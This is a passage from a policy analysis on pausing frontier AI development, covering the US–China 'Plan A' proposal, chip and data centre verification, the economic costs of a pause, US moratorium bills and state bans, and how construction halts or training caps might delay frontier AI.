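The most detailed proposal for such a pause is Plan A, set out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues). In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Larsen and colleagues offer the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

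Under the proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into secure data centres that each side can audit. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Training would take place only in audited clusters.

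Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the countries in Gan's main example can sustain one. Some of the plan's terms should help the pause last. Counting chips makes a secret programme harder to equip, and sharing safety research raises the value of staying in the deal. The plan also includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapses. Gan's model leaves out this deterrent, because a country in the model can respond to cheating only by restarting its own research.

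Plan A would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, which could shorten the time to respond. This reduces the danger of one company or country gaining control, but it also makes the rivals more evenly matched. If two countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

Open research carries a second risk. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware that data centre inspections would miss. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but the commenter wants penalties for spreading new ideas. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

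A complete and permanent pause would avoid some of these problems, but Larsen and colleagues expect it to collapse within years or decades, with the risk of a secret project growing in the meantime (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give their own plan a 3–15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He argues that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI doesn't by itself give both governments a reason to keep a bargain.

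### Are large data centres easier to inspect?

The building boom has also made some of the inspectors' work easier, because frontier AI now depends on sites that are hard to hide. SpaceX, for example, was approaching 1.44 million AI chips in September 2026 and building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them, as Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. The chips are also easy to trace to their source, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

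According to an interview with Kokotajlo, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is small compared with what the companies already spend, which suggests that cost alone need not prevent monitoring. Gan's monitoring cost has no dollar value, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

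But the remaining 1% grows with the stock. At the end of 2025 it would have been about 160,000 H100-equivalents. After two more years of growth at 3.3 times a year, it would be about 1.7 million, as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. No single project could easily gather all of it. Rodriguez and Cox add that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones. During a full pause, however, the declared projects stop advancing, so a secret project would only have to reach the level where they stopped.

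Finding chips is also much easier than telling whether they are serving customers or training a new model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any slowdown short of switching the chips off requires companies to report how they use their compute and outside auditors to check the reports. Knowing only the total compute used for training, or the split between training and inference, probably wouldn't stop a determined cheat (*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*).

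In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, including who ran it and which chips, model and data it used. They think basic checks on these logs would leave too many loopholes, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

The tools for verifying an agreement between governments that don't trust each other much aren't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed to a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is easier to verify at a large site than at many small ones, but it would stop the products people pay for. Better verification would make a pause much cheaper by letting those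 products keep running.

### Who would lose from a pause?

Ending the boom may cost the United States as a whole less than the size of the spending suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American GDP, so the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

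Rising share prices matter about as much as the building, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the building and the stock market gains raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which Furman says is nothing like a recession. He stresses that this is only one model. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI and can't show how badly investors would react to a sudden ban.

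The losses would fall on some groups much more heavily than others.

Shareholders have the most obvious stake in whether a pause happens. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Share prices depend on future profits, so a pause could make them fall sharply even if it didn't affect current sales.

**Lenders** need data centres to earn enough to repay their debts. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) argues that the five largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. A pause would let these companies cancel some purchases, so bankruptcy looks more likely for specialist clouds with large debts than for Alphabet or Microsoft. More lenders may soon have a stake. In August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions announced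 plans to turn AI computing equipment into an asset that investors can buy, though they had not yet signed final agreements (Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*).

**Suppliers** would lose orders, and many are abroad. Because imports make up a large share in Furman's estimate, a pause would be cheaper for the United States but more expensive for places such as Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment. Their governments might resist a pause, and an agreement to track chips would need their help.

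**Workers** who build and equip data centres would lose jobs, and other builders might not hire them quickly, since most other commercial construction is already shrinking. The effect on the whole economy would be modest. A 0.3-point rise in the unemployment rate is about half a million people, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had only small and mixed effects on the labour market so far.

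**Tax authorities** would collect less from companies, workers and investors. By Furman's figures, 0.6% of GDP is about $200 billion a year. If federal taxes take about 17% of that, the federal government would lose roughly $35 billion a year, plus some of the tax on stock market gains. Towns that had counted on property taxes from new data centres would lose those too.

Some people would gain from a pause, which could lower interest rates and the prices of electricity and memory chips. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres squeezed it out. But the gains from a pause would be spread across millions of people, whereas a chipmaker facing cancelled orders would have a strong reason to lobby against it. Politicians also like good economic news, and President Trump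 celebrated when the economy grew at a 3.4% rate that quarter, helped by AI investment.

The companies building AI infrastructure might not all oppose a pause. In the earlier example of four racing firms, each would have been better off if all had held back. But an agreement saves firms the most money if they make it before buying the chips. After that, it saves only future spending, and they still need customers for the chips they own.

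The economic cost of stopping also rises if governments wait. Furman estimates that if data centre investment keeps growing by another 0.5% of GDP each year, it will be adding 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2028, before counting any effect from share prices.

### Could paused labs live on their existing models?

A pause on developing stronger models could still let labs sell their existing ones, and could free up compute to serve more customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, a lab cuts the share of its compute used for capability research from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Labs were turning customers away for lack of chips for much of 2026, so at least some of the extra capacity would bring in revenue.

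The savings could also be large. If half of the $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026 goes to R&D, ending that research would free chips that cost about $25 billion a year, more than half of the cash it expects to burn. But the company would save the money only if it could cancel its contracts or find paying users for the chips.

Labs could probably keep most of their current revenue for a while during a pause, especially if Glyman is right that many businesses already have models good enough for their work. Keeping prices up would be harder. If every lab stopped improving its best model, competitors' models would become more alike, especially if labs that were behind could still catch up, and customers would choose the cheapest.

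Expected growth is a bigger obstacle to a pause than current sales. OpenAI's plans for 2027 assume that its revenue will triple, and cloud companies have ordered equipment based on similar forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects that a slower path to superintelligence would still allow plenty of growth. In Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But that growth comes from AI far more capable than today's. A pause in 2026 or 2027 would begin with weaker models, so investors would have to wait for the returns they expected.

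## Could limiting data centre construction slow frontier AI?

A halt to data centre construction could slow frontier AI, but a halt in the United States alone would probably do little in its first year, because labs could take over chips that other customers now use. After three years, the delay to frontier AI could range from a month to more than two years, depending mainly on whether chips meant for American sites could be used elsewhere.

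Many people who want to limit construction are worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and are not trying to slow AI. They might accept new data centres that avoided those problems.

### The moratorium bill in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is the most far-reaching American proposal to limit construction. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026 as S. 4214, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442, in June.

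The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. Work could not "commence or proceed", so companies would also have to stop building at half-finished sites. The halt would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also cover any site of more than 20 megawatts that either cools its hardware with liquid or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of servers. Some large data centres that have nothing to do with AI would meet this second test.

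Only a new law could end the halt. It would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. It would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and allow nearby communities to reject them. Congress has not come close to agreeing on most of this, so the halt could last for years.

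The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws, which at first would mean almost every country.

Supporters of the bill give different reasons for it. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office calls it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentions surveillance and deepfakes as well as economic and environmental harm. Terri Sewell, a cosponsor from Alabama, emphasises data centres' demand for water and other public resources in *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

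Neither version has got past committee. The Senate bill had no cosponsors by April, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), and the House bill went to two committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9442 (119th) Policy Lenses*. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### Limits meant to protect bills, water and land

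In November 2026 Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a national data centre moratorium, in a list of priorities on X rather than in a bill. His spokesperson told the Washington Examiner, in a story reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page, that the halt should last until Congress guarantees taxpayers "no rate increases". Data centres that paid for their own power could meet that condition and still be used to train larger models. Hawley has also cosponsored a bill that would require them to have their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

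On November 17, at an event hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Their reasons varied, judging by Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the grid and pollution, while Jim McGovern of Massachusetts accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch" on AI.

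On November 3, voters sided with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 measures that passed, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres. Three more local votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

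*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the local campaigns were mostly about water, electricity, land and noise. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several of its towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A company can usually respond to a local ban by building in the next county, so these votes probably affect where data centres are built more than how many are built. They could reduce the total more if they ruled out many of the few sites that already have enough electricity.

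State limits apply to a larger area, but Texas shows how easily they can fail. Governor Greg Abbott announced a moratorium on data centre approvals in September. An automated system kept issuing construction permits for another month, covering 17 data centres, before the state suspended them, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). Abbott lost the November election, and his office then told the state regulator to resume approvals. SpaceX soon got a permit for a $24 billion site with its own 750-megawatt gas plant.

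Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January. Developers have about two months to get permits before then, so some may start building earlier than they had planned.

A national moratorium has better prospects than it did in July, when Siegel and Portuondo found little support for one (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has threatened a moratorium (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). The current chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026).

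But President Trump wants more data centres and could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A law that made technology companies pay for the power they need looks more likely. Newsweek reports that Trump said he would have signed a bill to do this that the Senate recently blocked. Such a law would slightly raise the cost of building data centres and might also weaken opposition to building them.

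### Proposals to limit AI development directly

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI rather than data centre construction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Companies would also have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

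According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors announced it in September. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to the bill's definition, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

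An older Senate bill uses the size of training runs only to decide which developers must follow its rules. It would require developers that start a run above 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Grok 4's training run was about five times that threshold.

Under a treaty drafted in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Countries would also have to move clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to sites that inspectors could monitor. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the training limit allows, and even DeepSeek's much cheaper R1 used four times the limit.

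A cap on training compute has to be far below today's largest runs to stay effective, because better algorithms let labs do more with the same compute. For the same reason, the draft restricts research on algorithms. No government has adopted the draft.

### What would happen after construction stopped

If Congress passed S. 4214 and the government enforced it, existing data centres would keep running. The bill limits construction but not training, so a lab could start the largest training run to date the next day.

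A construction halt would limit capacity sooner if it also stopped work at unfinished sites. If a law blocked only new projects, those already under way would add capacity for another year or two, based on Epoch AI's estimates of lead times.

If construction were limited, companies would try to get more out of the data centres they have. Replacing old chips with newer ones gives more computing from the same electricity. S. 4214 would ban "upgrading", but it does not define the word, so courts might have to decide whether a company could replace a broken server with a better one.

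Companies might also be tempted to convert ordinary data centres to AI use. By the disputed figures cited earlier, Microsoft uses only 2 of its 12 gigawatts for AI chips. Switching another 2 gigawatts to AI chips would double its AI capacity, although many older buildings lack the necessary cooling. The bill would probably treat a conversion on that scale as a new AI data centre, but inspectors would have to notice it.

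If construction were limited, labs would outbid other users for chips already in operation. The five leading labs used perhaps 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They could double their compute without any new chips by raising their share to 80%. They could also move chips from serving customers to research, although that would cost them revenue.

How long this reserve lasts depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. If the stock stopped growing, labs expanding at their usual rate of 3.3-fold a year would use up the reserve in seven months. If the stock still grew 2.4-fold a year, the reserve would last a little over two years.

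### How long would the delay be?

The estimates below assume that, without a halt, labs' compute would have grown 3.3-fold a year and three-quarters of new AI chips would have gone to the United States. They also assume that labs can double their share of total compute. Each halving of a lab's compute delays a given level of capability by two to seven months, as estimated earlier.

If half of the chips meant for the United States were used elsewhere, the world's stock would grow about 2.4-fold in the first year, compared with about 1.6-fold if none were. The table assumes that these growth rates continue.

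| What happens to the world's AI compute | Delay after 1 year | Delay after 2 years | Delay after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.4-fold a year | none | none | 1–3 months |
| Grows 1.6-fold a year | almost none | 2–8 months | 4–15 months |
| Stops growing | 1–5 months | 5–17 months | 8–29 months |

A moratorium on new permits would have about the effect shown in the first row, or less while companies finished their current projects. The effect of S. 4214 would probably fall between those in the second and third rows, because its export ban would keep most displaced chips from going abroad. A three-year halt under that bill might therefore delay frontier AI by 4 to 29 months.

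The top of each range assumes that algorithms also improve more slowly when labs have fewer chips. The bottom assumes that they don't, and that AI systems keep speeding up research.

How long the labs' reserve would last also depends on their share of the world's AI compute when the halt begins. If they already had 60%, it would last about three months instead of seven. A 60% share seems possible by 2027, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total.

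Companies could also make up some of the delay afterwards by stockpiling chips during the halt and installing them as soon as it ended. This kind of compute overhang makes a pause hard to sustain.

### Would the building move abroad?

Companies with large spending commitments would have good reason to build in other countries. If exports stayed legal, they could send chips to any friendly country with enough electricity, although building data centres there would take a year or more.

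Finished sites would be quicker to use, including the gigawatt or so in Southeast Asia that the new limits on Chinese companies might free.

The export ban in S. 4214 is meant to close this route, but most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the ban would work only if American law also covered chips shipped directly from Taiwan to other countries. The US government already controls some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Extending those controls to nearly every country would hurt Taiwan's largest customers and be hard to enforce without Taiwan's help.

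The export ban also gives other countries a reason to copy the law, because they could then buy chips again. This incentive is weakest for China, which already can't buy the best American chips legally.

### Would China catch up?

Opponents of a halt can argue that China would keep building while the United States stopped. China has abundant electricity, and an American law can't stop a Chinese company from using Chinese chips.

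The gap is large, though. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) reports that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The main reason is that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

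Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. If Colossus 2 stopped growing and Horinger grew 3.3-fold a year, Horinger would catch up in about 27 months. If Horinger only doubled each year, catching up would take nearly four years. The slower rate may be more realistic, because an American halt would not give Huawei more chips.

Comparing two sites can't show how much compute each country has. Chinese labs could also spread work over several data centres and keep learning from American models. A halt would leave them less to copy, but would not stop them from catching up with existing models.

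The United States could probably halt construction for a year or two without losing its lead in compute. A longer halt would be riskier unless China also slowed down. S. 4214 quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of a pause. Hassabis said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei said he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did. The bill's halt would not depend on other countries or companies doing the same.

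For people who fear losing control of AI, keeping the American lead is not enough, because a disaster at a Chinese lab could be as bad as one at an American lab. A halt to data centre construction would not prevent such a disaster if it only changed which country developed dangerous AI first.

### Would scarcity favour the richest labs?

When chips are scarce, the highest bidder gets them, so a construction halt would make it even harder for universities, startups and ordinary businesses to compete. Cloud companies could charge more for renting out equipment they already own, so some of them might welcome a halt.

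If data centre construction were halted, owning chips could matter more than having money. Google could more than double DeepMind's compute by taking chips from its cloud customers and other products. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute and would be left with contracts for data centres that nobody could finish.

One reply is that even the winner would have fewer chips than without the halt. It would run fewer experiments, so its algorithms would probably improve more slowly too.

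The objection and the reply can both be right, because the objection is about who leads and the reply is about how fast the leader moves. The reply is weaker if labs can find better algorithms with small experiments, or if AI researchers make up for the missing chips. A lab that gained a long lead might take more care, but it would also hold more power than any lab does now.

### Four places to apply a limit

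Governments could limit compute before it reaches a data centre, or limit what labs do with it afterwards.

| Point of control | Who can enforce it | How soon it slows AI | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Mainly Taiwan, and South Korea for memory, perhaps under American pressure | 3–6 months, as chips already sold reach data centres | Stockpile chips, or make them in countries that don't take part |
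| Chip exports | The US Commerce Department, with help from foreign customs officials | A few months for foreign labs | Smuggle chips, use shell companies or rent chips in a third country |
| Data centre construction | Congress, states and local governments | Months if work stops everywhere, 1–2 years if only new projects stop | Get permits early, upgrade existing sites or build elsewhere |
| Size of training runs | A regulator with access to labs' records | At the next large run | Hide or split runs, or use the compute for post-training and experiments |

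Limits on chip production would have the broadest effect, because a handful of factories supply the whole world. These limits would also affect hospitals, banks and other users that are not competing to build frontier AI, and Taiwan would have to give up much of its most valuable industry.

Export controls slow only foreign labs. They might speed up American labs, because chips that companies can't sell abroad become available at home. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill to restrict chip exports to "high-risk actors", went to the Senate Banking Committee in April.

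A limit on training runs is the most precise of the four, since labs could keep serving customers. But it has to cover more than the final run. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a cap set at GPT-4.5's level would not have stopped it. Labs could also put the rest of their R&D compute into better algorithms and post-training. To cover all of that, auditors would have to check how labs use their chips every day.

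Construction is the easiest of the four to see from outside, and limiting it is popular. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. But the economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition "demanding accountability" is different from one willing to stop construction nationally. If companies paid for their own power and water, many of those supporters might no longer want a ban.

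Limiting both data centre construction and AI training would work better than limiting either alone. A construction halt would still let labs train on the chips they already have, while a training cap would let them accumulate more chips to use when the cap ended or if they broke it. With both limits in place, a lab that broke the cap would have less compute, and inspectors would have fewer new sites to check.
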